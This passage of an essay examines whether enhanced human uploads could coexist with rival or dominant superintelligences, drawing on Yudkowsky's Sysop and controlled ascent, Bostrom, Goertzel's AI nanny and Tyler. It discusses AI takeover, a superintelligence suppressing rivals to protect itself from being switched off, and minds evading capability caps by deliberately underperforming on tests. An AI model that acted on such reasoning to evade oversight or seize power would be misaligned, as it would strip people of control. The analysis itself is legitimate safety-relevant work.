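*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka, adds that the order of changes could matter. In its example, Hitler gains perfect knowledge and then the power to edit his own mind. He might realize that he had been wrong about the Jews and stop hating them. If he gained the power first, he might edit his mind so that no later discovery could remove the hatred. The post includes a guess that between 5% and 50% of people would end up as monsters. Commenters suggested figures below 5% or around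 1%, and none of these numbers is based on data.

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's method already deals with the problem of order, because it considers all the ways a person might develop and acts only where they agree. That is a fair defence of a prediction, which can cover many possible lives at once, but Ruth will live only one of them and may make the wrong edit first.

Even the low guesses are worrying if everyone is allowed to enhance themselves. A random group of 100 people would include at least one such person 63% of the time if the rate is 1%, and more than 99% of the time if it is 5%.

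Moral agreement might not be enough to prevent conflict. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether future decision-makers will avoid all major moral mistakes and whether they will be motivated to act on what they know. They think a near-best future is very unlikely unless people work hard for it. Peace is a much lower standard, but motivation matters there too. Ruth could agree with the incumbent about what would be best for everyone and still want Jupiter for herself.

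### Do human wants run out?

People who have enough have little reason to fight. If the incumbent shares out the planets, as Yudkowsky once imagined, Ruth should need only a small part of her share for comfort, friendship and a long life. Status is an exception, because not everyone can have more of it than everyone else.

Not everyone's selfish wants would stay modest. One of Habryka's critics suggested that a selfish ruler might store most of the resources within reach to live longer, and keep only a small region of activity nearby. No stockpile is obviously large enough for someone who hopes to live until the stars go out. Habryka said that most people want children who will have children of their own, and that this alone would eventually fill the universe. Descendants would use up Ruth's share more slowly than hourly copies would, but if their number doubled every 30 years, the share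 would still shrink to a kilogram each in about 1,700 years.

Moral ambitions may be harder to satisfy than selfish ones, so an egoist who has enough might conflict less with the incumbent than someone committed to a moral theory. Carlsmith mentions the hope that people's selfish wants will level off as they grow richer, and that concern for others will then guide more of what they do. That concern could still lead to conflict, depending on what it is for. A classical utilitarian can always use another galaxy to create more happiness, and a negative utilitarian has reason to object to suffering wherever it occurs, including on the incumbent's computers.

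### Growing up slowly

If the danger lies in rapid change, people could grow more slowly. Yudkowsky advised humanity to "Take it sloooow" after superintelligence arrives. When a correspondent asked why humanity should not improve itself instead of relying on an AI, he answered that his plan was meant to give people breathing space to grow up.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, an essay on LessWrong, tries to define what it would mean to grow up on one's own terms. It compares a person to a computer program. The code determines what the program does next, and if someone interferes with a step, the computer is no longer running that program. People are harder to define this way, because the same person would turn out differently after different experiences. The essay therefore considers all the lives a person might lead, except those in which a superintelligence or a brilliant swindler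 remakes that person. The choices the person would reach in the remaining lives are legitimately their own. By this test, a superintelligence can't do someone's growing up for them, because too much help would make the result the superintelligence's work.

One commenter replied that the more likely danger is deference to the AI. People who let it decide everything may never develop the skills that good judgement requires. This prediction seems right for many people, but the essay is about whether people can keep their own judgement, not how many will.

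Uploads could also take practical precautions. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, one commenter suggested that an upload try each change for a while, then restore her earlier self, who would decide from a record of the trial whether to adopt it. Another pointed out that short trials catch sudden disasters but miss gradual drift, in which thousands of small changes each look sensible but together produce a psychopath. Uploads would need long trials to detect this drift.

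A fast upload has plenty of time for long trials. But Yudkowsky wanted to know what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". If Ruth ran at a thousand times normal speed, she would wait nearly 17 hours for a friend to finish a one-minute reply. To grow up with other people, she would have to stay close to their speed, which would make it much harder to catch up with the incumbent.

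Slow growth might make Ruth wiser and would help her keep her friends, but it would not necessarily make her agree with the incumbent. The care that protects her from sudden corruption also protects her from being talked out of her own aims.

### Choosing whom to upload

Another way to reduce the risk is to choose the right person to upload. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, expected the first upload to become superintelligent and compared the choice to deciding what sort of god to have. They would accept only volunteers aged 21 to 65 and exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violent crime or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including narcissistic and antisocial personality disorder. They would also exclude members of the research team and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

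Feygin and colleagues' ideal candidate is compassionate, averse to conflict and hopeful about humanity. The candidate also values achievement, stimulation and self-direction, which psychologists have linked to happiness, and cares little for tradition or power. Self-direction is an odd quality to look for in someone who might become superintelligent, because it means choosing one's own goals.

They propose selecting people in three stages:

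1. Applicants from all over the world supply basic information and a short essay.
2. Those who remain take a set of personality tests, deliberately long and tedious so that the half-hearted drop out.
3. A small group lives with the researchers for as long as the project can afford, so that the researchers can see how they behave from day to day.

The last stage would probably catch some people who only look suitable on paper. But Feygin and colleagues point out that the prize is a form of immortality, which gives candidates a strong reason to be on their best behaviour. The method also assumes that an upload begins with the donor's values. They accept that its own experiences will shape it afterwards, so choosing a good donor controls only its starting values. They would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them goes wrong.

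This advice applies to a world that can still choose who uploads first. In Ruth's world, anyone may upload on the same terms as she did, including people convicted of violent crimes and everyone the researchers had sent home.

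## Could many free superintelligences live side by side?

If nobody screens the people who upload, the number of superintelligences keeps growing and some of them will be dangerous. A single dominant power might restrain the dangerous ones. Suppose instead that several other AIs are about as strong as the incumbent, and that more enhanced people like Ruth join them every year.

A population of free superintelligences could probably survive its aggressors if defence is much easier than attack. Competition might still do slower damage by rewarding minds that give up their human traits to grow. To prevent that, the population would probably need common rules and some way to enforce them.

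### The ace of spades

Yudkowsky raised the problem of aggressors in 2001 while discussing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are uploads living in "polises", computers that Yudkowsky pictured as a few metres across with trillions of inhabitants or more. He complained that Egan never explains why being free, immortal and rich has made everyone peaceful, when a single aggressor is enough to start a war.

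Yudkowsky then imagined that each new AI to pass the human level founds a polis with its own rules, so that people can choose which rules to live under. Most are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Eventually one is an aggressor, and it swallows everyone in the Solar System who isn't behind the impregnable defences of an existing superintelligence. He compared this to turning over cards from a deck, where "sooner or later you'll turn up the ace of spades".

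His cards were AIs, but the argument works equally well for enhanced people. If each newcomer independently has a probability p of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among n newcomers is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance rises quickly even if p is 0.1%, which is lower than any guess of the share of people who would become monsters.

| Newcomers | Chance of at least one aggressor |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
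| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If all 8.2 billion people alive today enhanced themselves, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of being an aggressor, about 8.2 million of them would be aggressors. To keep the chance of even one aggressor below 1%, each person's chance of being one would have to be less than about one in 800 billion.

The formula assumes that each newcomer's risk is independent, which may not be true. Suppose everyone uses the same enhancement procedure, which has a 50% chance of being perfectly safe and a 50% chance of producing an aggressor 0.2% of the time. The average risk per person is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one aggressor among 5,000 people is only 50%, and adding more people doesn't raise it. The risk might also fall as procedures improve. If it started at 0.1% and halved after every thousand newcomers, the total chance of an aggressor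 would never go above about 86%. These are still terrible odds, so Yudkowsky's first step holds up fairly well. A large population that anyone can join will probably include an aggressor sooner or later.

### Could one aggressor beat all the others?

The next step is much weaker, because even in Yudkowsky's story, everyone behind an impregnable defence survives. He pointed out that weapons had advanced faster than defences during the twentieth century, and that no shield can withstand a direct hit from a nuclear weapon. But he wrote only that it "could go either way" whether attack would still be stronger at the limit of technology.

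The aggressor's size relative to all the others combined matters too. Suppose there are 1,000 equally strong powers and one of them attacks. If an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to win, it can't beat any of its neighbours. If it needs only a third, it can beat any one neighbour and grow by taking over what that neighbour owned. But the other 999 have good reason to unite against it as soon as they see what it is doing, and to beat them all it would have to win with about a thousandth of their resources.

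A late newcomer with an ordinary share of matter is therefore unlikely to conquer the others. It would have a better chance if it could grow in secret, or win its war before powers scattered around the Sun had exchanged enough messages to agree on a response.

Distance generally favours defenders. Whoever reaches a place first can fortify it with a small part of its resources, while an attacker has to carry its forces across empty space. One informal estimate puts the chance that defence is stronger in space at about 80%. But the structures that make the best use of a star's energy may be too large to dodge attacks, so a power that wanted safety might have to build something less efficient.

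All this applies to an aggressor who wants to take other people's resources. One who only wants to destroy has an easier task. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that countries took thousands of years to build, yet nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. It argues that at the limit of technology no defence will be good enough, even for a benevolent superintelligence. Its main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a patch of space falls into a more stable state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying all matter in its path. The essay gives a 50% chance that this is physically possible, and treats it as certain to end a galactic civilization if anyone started it.

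A conqueror would have no use for vacuum decay, which would kill the conqueror too. The essay suggests that the likeliest motive is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. A strict negative utilitarian, who prefers an empty galaxy to one with any suffering in it, could have that motive without being cruel or selfish. Having 999 times the resources wouldn't protect the other 999 powers from such a person. If a weapon like this exists and one mind can build it, the card-deck argument is complete.

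The conclusion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* depends on physics that nobody has established. One reader replied that a civilization with even one Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around a star, would be virtually invulnerable unless present physics is badly wrong. On this view, the danger is real but unlikely, and the essay's title overstates it. This correction seems fair, though a 50% chance for vacuum decay is not obviously too high, since physicists don't know whether the present state of space is the most stable one.

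Another reader of the same essay suggested that people could escape any single disaster by sending probes in many directions at close to the speed of light. Because the universe is expanding, some descendants of humanity could get permanently out of reach of even a disaster spreading at the speed of light. In a static universe, such a disaster would eventually catch them. The reader accepted that most of what humanity might have achieved could still be lost. The plan also wouldn't protect those who stay near the Sun.

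If defence is unbeatable, the ruler of one polis might create and torture trillions of people, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. Yudkowsky thought this problem was even worse. He proposed the Sysop largely because it would deal with both the aggressor and the torturer.

### Losing without a war

Even if defence is strong, nobody can make a doomsday weapon, and the superintelligences live in peace, some will still grow faster than others. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways this could gradually eliminate everything people value.

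In the first, uploads learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Omar, who has also uploaded, might find that a specialist firm can do his accounts better than he can, delete his own ability to do arithmetic, and buy the service instead. He might then do the same with language and eventually with decisions about his personal life. If Ruth keeps all these abilities because she enjoys using them, she will work less efficiently and lose business to Omar. If everyone who succeeds is like Omar, the economy may end up as modules trading with modules, and it could be immensely rich and capable with no conscious beings left to enjoy it.

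Bostrom saw a possible escape, though no good reason to rely on it. Modules might work well only when they fit each other closely, and then the most efficient unit could be about as complex as a human mind.

In his second scenario, minds remain conscious, but only work gives them a competitive advantage. Humour, love, sport and conversation helped people's ancestors survive and have children, but they may not remain useful. The most successful worker might be one who does only drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

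Both scenarios differ from the last two centuries, in which people have become richer and had more leisure. Bostrom thought this period was an exception. People today don't try very hard to maximize their descendants (men don't compete to donate to sperm banks, for example), and human children take many years to grow up, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Uploads could multiply faster than any economy, even one that settled space in all directions at the speed of light, so average income would fall until most of them could no longer afford another copy. Yudkowsky's rule that copies must share their original's matter would at least confine this poverty to the people who did the copying.

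Bostrom doubted that play and art would survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Uploads don't need to attract mates to reproduce, and an auditor could certify a mind's abilities by inspecting it directly, much as a bank trusts financial records more than an expensive watch. Showing off can also be pure waste, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest held ceremonies where they competed by destroying their own wealth.

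### How much of a handicap is being human?

Bostrom distinguished two ways of losing this kind of competition. People who keep their human traits might run out of resources and die, or they might live on comfortably while owning a shrinking share of everything. He considered the second outcome a disaster too, because nearly all the matter within reach would go to waste. That outcome would also gradually deprive Ruth of any influence over what the other powers do.

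The more her human traits slow her down, the faster her share shrinks. Suppose a minority that puts growth first starts with 1% of all wealth and grows its wealth by 10% a year. If everyone else's wealth grows by 9% a year, the minority will own half of everything in about 500 years. If everyone else's grows by 8%, that takes 250 years, and at 5% it takes a century.

But the star's output limits growth near it. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts. If its use of power rises in proportion to its wealth, the whole population in the 9% case will need the Sun's entire output after about 350 years, when the minority still owns only a fifth of the wealth. After that, someone who wants more energy has to buy it, steal it or leave for another star. If Ruth refuses to sell and can defend what she has, her share stops shrinking. In the 5% case, the fast growers take over well before anyone reaches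 the limit.

Secure property would therefore protect people with a small handicap, but Bostrom gave several reasons why this protection might not last. Powerful growth-first minds might rob their neighbours or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. A few of the people with human values might abandon those values in each generation, and unless as many people returned to them, the group would keep shrinking. Ruth and a million others might all want humanlike minds to exist in the far future, but each might leave the others to pay for them.

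Ruth might still avoid the handicap by copying Omar's methods now and enjoying the proceeds later. AI researchers use the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the claim that good minds can always do this. The assumption is plausible when the competitor is a paperclip maximizer, since both sides need the same computers and weapons and differ only in what they finally make. Ruth wouldn't need to change herself, because she could own the factories and have tireless AIs run them, as a landowner hires people who farm better than she does. Human values could therefore remain influential even if human labour is slow.

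The assumption fails against a mind that values growth for its own sake, which some writers call having locust-like values. A locust would burn most of the fuel in one galaxy to reach the next slightly sooner, while Ruth, or even the paperclip maximizer, needs to have something left at the end. Ruth also can't bargain with a locust. Ordinary competitors in an arms race both gain by agreeing to slow down, because both would prefer to spend less on weapons, but a locust wouldn't mind the race and so would have no reason to agree.

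Physics may limit what a locust gains by being wasteful. Reaching 99.9% of the speed of light takes a ship about 3.5 times as much energy as reaching 99%, but gets it to a star 100 light years away only eleven months sooner. But if whoever arrives first can fortify the star and keep it, those eleven months could decide who owns it.

Ruth might have other disadvantages that she could remove only by giving up something she cares about. She might refuse to lie or steal, or want to protect relatives who still have fragile biological bodies. She also wants to remain herself, so she tests every change to her mind before adopting it. If a useful edit takes each of them a month to make and Ruth spends another month testing it, Omar improves twice as fast. But if he is too careless, his later versions may lose the drive to grow that made him successful. Competition would probably favour minds that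 take some care over their values, but possibly less care than Ruth wants.

A world full of locusts might not be worthless. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, many of them would be conscious. Kindness to the weak is harder to explain as a by-product of growth, and it would probably be among the first traits to disappear. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say more, so it would be reckless to let such a world develop just to find out.

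### What competition might preserve

The optimistic case begins with biology, where fierce competition hasn't made life uniform. Plankton live under constant pressure in an ocean with few places to hide, yet a great many species of them survive. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be best at everything. When one species becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, and its advantage shrinks. Among minds that can form alliances, the same thing could happen faster and on purpose.

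Competition also produced much of what people admire in one another. Affection and loyalty helped individuals work together, and groups that worked together beat those that didn't. Even anger is useful, because it makes people punish cheats. Other social animals have simpler versions of these feelings, which suggests that they might appear again among superintelligences.

Game theory gives a rough idea of when honesty pays. Suppose two minds trade repeatedly and each gains 3 units in every honest round. One that cheats gains 5 units once, and after that neither trusts the other and each gains only 1 unit a round. If w is the chance that there will be another round, honesty pays when

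3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w)

This is true whenever w is at least one half. Superintelligences that lived indefinitely and never forgot a betrayal would easily meet this condition. They might also be able to inspect one another's minds, which would make cheating difficult.

The calculation assumes that the victim survives the first betrayal. If cheating means destroying the other mind and taking its computers, there is no next round and w is zero. Trust can therefore grow only among minds that are hard to destroy, so the hopeful argument about cooperation depends on the same unanswered question as the card-deck argument.

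Cooperation also works best between minds of roughly equal power. A superintelligent Ruth has something to offer other superintelligences and can hurt them if they cheat her. Her unenhanced neighbours can do neither, so the superintelligences might be honest with one another while ignoring everyone else. This gives even people who don't want to dominate others a reason to enhance themselves.

Very good cooperation might even end pluralism. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a general sent to conquer a province might keep it, and tax collectors might keep the taxes. A superintelligence could send a copy of itself instead. If it can keep its copies from diverging, it can hold together on a far larger scale than any human empire, and the competition could end with one power.

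*God Hates Singletons*, Wolf Tivy's essay in Palladium, argues that a single power could not rule everything permanently, because no mind or state can stay unified for long. Any large power needs specialized parts, such as armies, industries and intelligence services, and their interests conflict even when they agree on the ultimate goal. An outside threat can hold them together, but a power that rules everything faces no such threat. Its parts then start to compete, and the values it started with are lost in the struggle. The power also changes the world so much that its original aims stop making sense, as Tivy thinks has happened to the eighteenth-century American idea of liberty.

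Tivy supports this with mathematics. MIRI spent years looking for a design for an agent that could prove it would keep its goals and cooperate with its own copies. It ran into theorems, such as Gödel's, which show that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic can't prove everything about itself. Tivy takes this as a strong hint that stable unity is impossible.

The hint is weaker than it looks, because a singleton only has to notice threats and deal with them, not prove that it will last. People run banks and armies quite well without such proofs. A singleton that fell apart after 10,000 years would still have had plenty of time to stop Ruth. If Tivy is right, Ruth has the same problem, because her thousand copies would quarrel too, as would any coalition of enhanced people. The argument is a decent reason to doubt that any one power will rule forever, but it doesn't show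 that many will share power at any particular time.

Palladium's essay predicts that competition will preserve friendship, play, honour and even some version of sex among future minds, because each solves a problem that any intelligent beings would face. But it also says that artificial general intelligence will cause human extinction if it works, so these minds might get along well with one another but with no humans among them.

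### What a single power would take away

A world of many powers also has safeguards that a single power removes. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom lists what can happen today when one country goes badly wrong:

- other countries may overtake it;
- they may intervene or invade;
- some of its people may leave;
- it may benefit from technology developed elsewhere;
- the example of happier countries may inspire its citizens to reform or revolt.

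None of this can help if the bad government is the only one. A wise singleton might deliberately keep different societies within it, which would restore some of the protection, but people would have to rely on its wisdom.

These safeguards would be weaker among superintelligences than among countries. If defences are impregnable, outsiders can't intervene, and the ruler of a polis can stop its inhabitants from leaving by denying them access to a network. Ideas and inventions might still get in if the ruler wanted them. The first safeguard also has a drawback, because competition would harm a society that spent its wealth on music and conversation as much as one with a ruinous economic system, and it would be hard to get one effect without the other.

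Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international institutions. This is weak evidence about superintelligences, because several powers have remained after every step so far.

### Rules without a ruler

Bostrom sees two options for people who want many powers to coexist without the fastest growers ending up with everything. They can prevent minds that put growth first from appearing, or they can change the rules so that other minds do at least as well.

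He argues that prevention can't fully solve the problem. Error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfectly reliable, but minds also change when they learn, combine or enhance themselves. A society would have to ban all experiments to exclude every dangerous change, and it would then stagnate. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure for more copies, and there is no decent way to get rid of them.

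Changing the rules seems more promising. A society could tax the outsourcing of mental abilities and use the money to support minds that keep them. Growth-first minds could go on doing useful work, and the others would keep a secure place. But the tax would slow the whole society's growth. If one power adopts it and its neighbours don't, they gradually outgrow that power, and selection continues among powers instead of among individuals. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because only a singleton has no competitors that could overtake it if it grew slowly.

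That conclusion is too strong if everyone's territory is fixed and easy to defend. A slow-growing society could then keep what it has without anyone's permission, although it might get little of what is still unclaimed. His argument is much more convincing if territory is insecure or much is still unclaimed.

Bostrom described a way that conflict could lead to safety. A war over resources would probably not divide neatly into humanlike minds against growth-first minds. Each side would want allies, and advanced minds might be able to let others scan them to prove that they had committed themselves permanently. Some people like Ruth could bargain for a guaranteed place in the coalition that eventually won, and they would be safe for good because its members couldn't change sides afterwards. Bostrom thought it would be better to agree on such an alliance without a war, but warned that a single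 world order could become a permanent tyranny.

The alliance wouldn't need a ruler. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to anyone else who follows it. Once enough powers have adopted the code and can check on one another, joining is in everyone else's interest. Such a code could allow people to enhance themselves as much as they liked and require everyone to act together against a conqueror, a torturer or a locust. But if it covered everyone and its members could reliably enforce it, Bostrom would count them together as a singleton.

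## Would a dominant superintelligence let people enhance themselves freely?

A singleton, whether one mind or an alliance with a shared code, could stop Ruth from growing. If it didn't care about people, it would probably hold her below the point at which she could threaten it. If it did care, it would probably let her become far more intelligent than anyone alive today, but it would keep control of whatever she could use to hurt others.

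### An incumbent that does not care about people

Tim Tyler argues in *The Second Superintelligence* that a superintelligence will normally be inclined to prevent others with different goals from establishing themselves. A second superintelligence might one day get in the way of the first one's goals, so the first is more likely to achieve them, whatever they are, if the second never exists.

Companies have the same reason to eliminate one another, yet many coexist. Tyler replies that companies do merge into larger and larger ones, and would do so more if the law didn't limit mergers and forbid cartels. A dominant superintelligence would have no regulator above it. If two superintelligences appeared at about the same time, Tyler would expect each to try to eclipse the other, and would prefer that one win easily because fewer people might die.

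A rough calculation shows how strong the motive is. The incumbent gains by blocking Ruth whenever

p × s > c

Here p is the chance that Ruth grows strong enough to take something from the incumbent, s is the share of the incumbent's resources that she would then take, and c is the share that blocking her would use up. If p is one in a million and s is a tenth, the incumbent's expected loss is a ten-millionth of everything it has. If it owns half the planets and 8.2 billion people split the rest equally, that loss is 820 times Ruth's own share. Refusing to sell her more computers would use up almost nothing by comparison.

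In some circumstances, tolerating Ruth would take less effort than stopping her. If the incumbent can stop her next year as easily as today, it loses nothing by waiting, and watching her takes little effort. Tyler similarly thinks that individual robots would pose little threat to a global intelligence because their brains would be small. Stopping Ruth could also take a lot of effort if millions of other enhanced people would defend her. But even an incumbent with modest goals may have a reason to stop her. If it only wants to study prime numbers on one small moon, it has no use for Ruth's matter, but it still doesn't want anyone to switch it off.

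A secure incumbent can therefore safely tolerate more than an insecure one can. This is bad for Ruth, because an indifferent incumbent that has left people alive may well have lacked the power to remove them. Such an incumbent would have the most reason to act against her early, while she is still weak.

### The Sysop

Tyler's argument applies to caring incumbents too. If the incumbent wants to protect people, a superintelligent torturer would threaten that goal. Yudkowsky's Sysop is an attempt to stop the torturer while leaving everyone else as free as possible. Yudkowsky called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself", and expected it to come about roughly as follows:

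1. A friendly AI becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology, or something better, by the quickest route.
2. It turns itself into the Sysop, or builds one, and spreads tiny machines everywhere so that a single system underlies all matter.
3. It offers everyone alive the choice of uploading or staying on Earth, with time to think about it, and from then on acts as their operating system.

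Ruth could ask the Sysop to make her superintelligent, and it would agree. But it would refuse to kill someone for her, to give her more than her share of the Solar System, or to upload or upgrade anyone against their will.

If Ruth hated feeling supervised, the system could work without her noticing it. She could do anything with the matter she owned, but if she tried to turn it into a laser aimed at Omar's house, she would get an error message. People could also live in communities with their own rules, which would run on top of the Sysop as programs run on an operating system. Yudkowsky doubted that the real future would look so familiar.

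The Sysop has to underlie everything because otherwise someone could torture others behind unbreakable defences, in what Yudkowsky called a "hell polis". The torture could go on for as long as the polis had power. The surest way to prevent it is for the Sysop to be there before the defences are built, so that it can intervene if someone tries to set up a virtual world where they can abuse another conscious being.

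This protection takes away more privacy than one might expect from the transparent version. A hell polis is a computation that need not affect anything outside its own computer. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep a presence even on an Earth full of people who had refused new technology, so that nobody there could use a home computer to create and torment an AI. The Sysop must therefore know what every powerful computer is doing, including the ones running people. A superintelligent Ruth might imagine a victim in such detail that the victim was conscious, and the crime would then take place entirely inside her mind.

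Yudkowsky's later plan, to follow what a wiser humanity would want, might undo this protection. If a selfish majority approved the rule he feared, that anyone may do anything with a computer, the incumbent would have to permit hell polises.

### Guardians that stay out of sight

Bostrom thought that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. He warned against assuming that it would be rigid and meddlesome like a large human bureaucracy. An agency with a technological lead could also prevent others from catching up mainly in the areas essential to its security.

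Under such a guardian, Ruth might enhance herself for centuries and feel free, noticing no restrictions until she tried to build a weapon and her factory failed. But she can't argue with rules she doesn't know exist, so a decent guardian would at least have to publish them.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, similarly imagined a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanishes when nobody needs it. His most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and tried to act on his behalf. As with the Sysop, he thought that programmers should not build his preference for this kind of superintelligence into a friendly AI.

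The Sysop's disappearance is hard to reconcile with the reasons for having one. If any newcomer might be an aggressor or build a hell polis, the danger returns as soon as the Sysop leaves. The Sysop could leave safely only if people had by then learned to enforce the rules themselves, or if nobody could become dangerous any more.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the discussion that even a very generous plan is still one group's plan for everyone else, and that many people would see an AI built to take over the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into fair shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it. He is right, but people who never agreed to the division could still object to someone else deciding it for them, even if their shares were fair.

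### Goertzel's two options

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a starker choice between two kinds of AI. The first, which he nicknamed "AI Buddha", improves itself without limit and follows a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth. The second, "AI Big Brother", is a steward that keeps itself and humanity roughly as they are and forbids dangerous technology.

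Voluntary Joyous Growth means maximizing happiness, growth and choice, where growth is an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. An AI that maximized only happiness might turn everything into endless pleasure with no thought. An AI that maximized happiness and growth but not choice might painlessly replace people with happier and more inventive minds. Including choice lets people stay as they are, or even be unhappy, if they prefer.

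An incumbent with these aims would welcome Ruth's enhancement, because she would be choosing to grow. But it would weigh choice against the other two aims, happiness and growth. When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. If Ruth and the incumbent both wanted Jupiter, the incumbent might decide it could make better use of the planet. If Ruth and an unenhanced neighbour wanted the same lake, Ruth would probably get it. Goertzel also considered putting choice first and using the other two aims only to settle conflicts. He liked this less, because people might then choose to play video games alone forever.

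The steward would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and would improve itself only in an emergency such as an alien invasion. It would search surveillance data for people developing forbidden technology. Goertzel imagined that it might scan everyone's brain to prevent thoughts about murder or about creating minds that could compete with it. It would exist partly to stop people like Ruth. Within the limits it set, people could live very well, perhaps in small city-states of like-minded neighbours, and make progress in mathematics, music and art. The steward and selected scientists could study riskier technologies slowly, going further only if the steward and the vast majority of people agreed.

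Goertzel tentatively preferred Voluntary Joyous Growth, but wanted experiments with simpler self-modifying AIs before anyone decided. Seven years later he leaned the other way. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a guardian about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which would hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. His later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also allowed for a guardian that would hold back superintelligence forever. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making such a machine safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence.

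Goertzel designed these guardians for a world that has no superintelligence yet. A guardian that is only slightly more intelligent than people must stop them almost as soon as they begin to enhance themselves, or the first to succeed will surpass it. A superintelligence that is already vastly superior to everyone can allow more enhancement before anyone becomes a rival.

### Four ways to limit enhancement

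A dominant superintelligence could restrict enhancement without banning it. It could cap how capable people become or how fast they improve, check their values, or let them think without limit while restricting what they can do.

**A cap on capability** might let Ruth grow until she had a hundredth of the incumbent's ability. She would be unable to understand anything that requires a greater mind, which might include the incumbent's reasons for its decisions. The cap would also have to cover groups, because a thousand copies of Ruth might together exceed it. Her ability would be difficult to measure, because she could deliberately do badly on tests. The incumbent could count her computers instead, but better software would then let her exceed the cap without adding computers. The cap can rise while the incumbent is still growing, but once the incumbent has reached its own limit, Ruth can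 never grow further.

**A cap on speed** costs her only time. Yudkowsky designed one for young AIs and called it "controlled ascent". His example is an AI that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. It keeps count of those that its programmers have not yet approved:

- At 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers.
- If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.
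- At 51,050, a separate emergency mechanism shuts it down in case it has ignored the rule.

The AI checks the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. If the programmers approve its work more often, it can keep running at full speed. Ruth could likewise grow as fast as someone could check her, and a superintelligent incumbent could check her very quickly.

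Yudkowsky pointed out that the counter measures the number of improvements, not how much each one adds. If each of 50,000 improvements makes Ruth 0.001% more capable, she ends up about 1.6 times as capable as before. If each adds 0.01%, she ends up about 148 times as capable. A speed limit also only delays her becoming the incumbent's equal, so it helps only if someone uses the delay to find out what she is becoming.

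**Checks on values** would let good people enhance themselves as much as they liked. Ruth would have to satisfy the incumbent about her values as well as her actions. A strict negative utilitarian who would never hurt anyone might fail the test. Even a good test would make many mistakes. If all 8.2 billion people took a test that was right 99% of the time, and one in 1,000 of them was an aggressor, it would refuse about 82 million harmless people and pass 82,000 aggressors.

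Ruth's values might also change after she passed the test, so she would have to retake it at every stage. Goertzel had a hunch that abstract principles survive repeated self-modification much better than specific rules such as "Don't kill humans". If he is right, her sincere promise today to follow a specific rule is weak evidence about what she will do after a million edits to herself.

**Unlimited thought with limited means of action** is roughly the Sysop's policy. It restricts peaceful people the least, since they could think about anything as deeply as their share of matter allowed, though imagining a conscious victim would have to be an exception. Speech is another problem, because talking is an action. If Ruth talks a thousand unenhanced neighbours into giving her their shares, the Sysop has to decide whether a mind so much greater than theirs persuaded or coerced them. She might also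 find a flaw in the Sysop by thought alone, and then need only one permitted action to exploit it.

A caring and secure incumbent would probably restrict what people do and limit how fast they enhance themselves, at least for those approaching its own level. A cap on capability would be safer for the incumbent, but it would punish everyone for what a few might do. Checks on people's values are too error-prone to be the main defence, though they might help the incumbent decide whom to watch closely.

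### Can an incumbent supervise its equals?

Someone asked Goertzel how his AI nanny would notice that a person had built something more intelligent than the nanny. Goertzel compared the nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. This answer is reasonable if people remain far less intelligent than the nanny, but free enhancement lets them become as intelligent as it is.

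Another of Goertzel's answers has the same weakness. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this reasoning applies to AIs competing with rough equals, and that the nanny would have none. That reply no longer holds once Ruth is the nanny's equal. A nanny that was gentle with people who couldn't threaten it might become harsher as they caught up.

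Yudkowsky held that, for AIs that outgrow their programmers, "beyond a certain point, safeguards must be cooperative", meaning the AI itself has to see the reason for them. Ruth's supervisor is much stronger than a team of human programmers, but Ruth would still be far easier to supervise if she agreed with the limits.

If she doesn't agree, the incumbent still has the tools that uploading gives to whoever controls the computer. It can also run her slowly. If it thinks a thousand times as fast as she does, it has nearly three years to study each day of her thoughts. Most chess players could beat an equal if they had a thousand times as long for every move. The incumbent could also put a copy of her in a simulated world to see what she would do.

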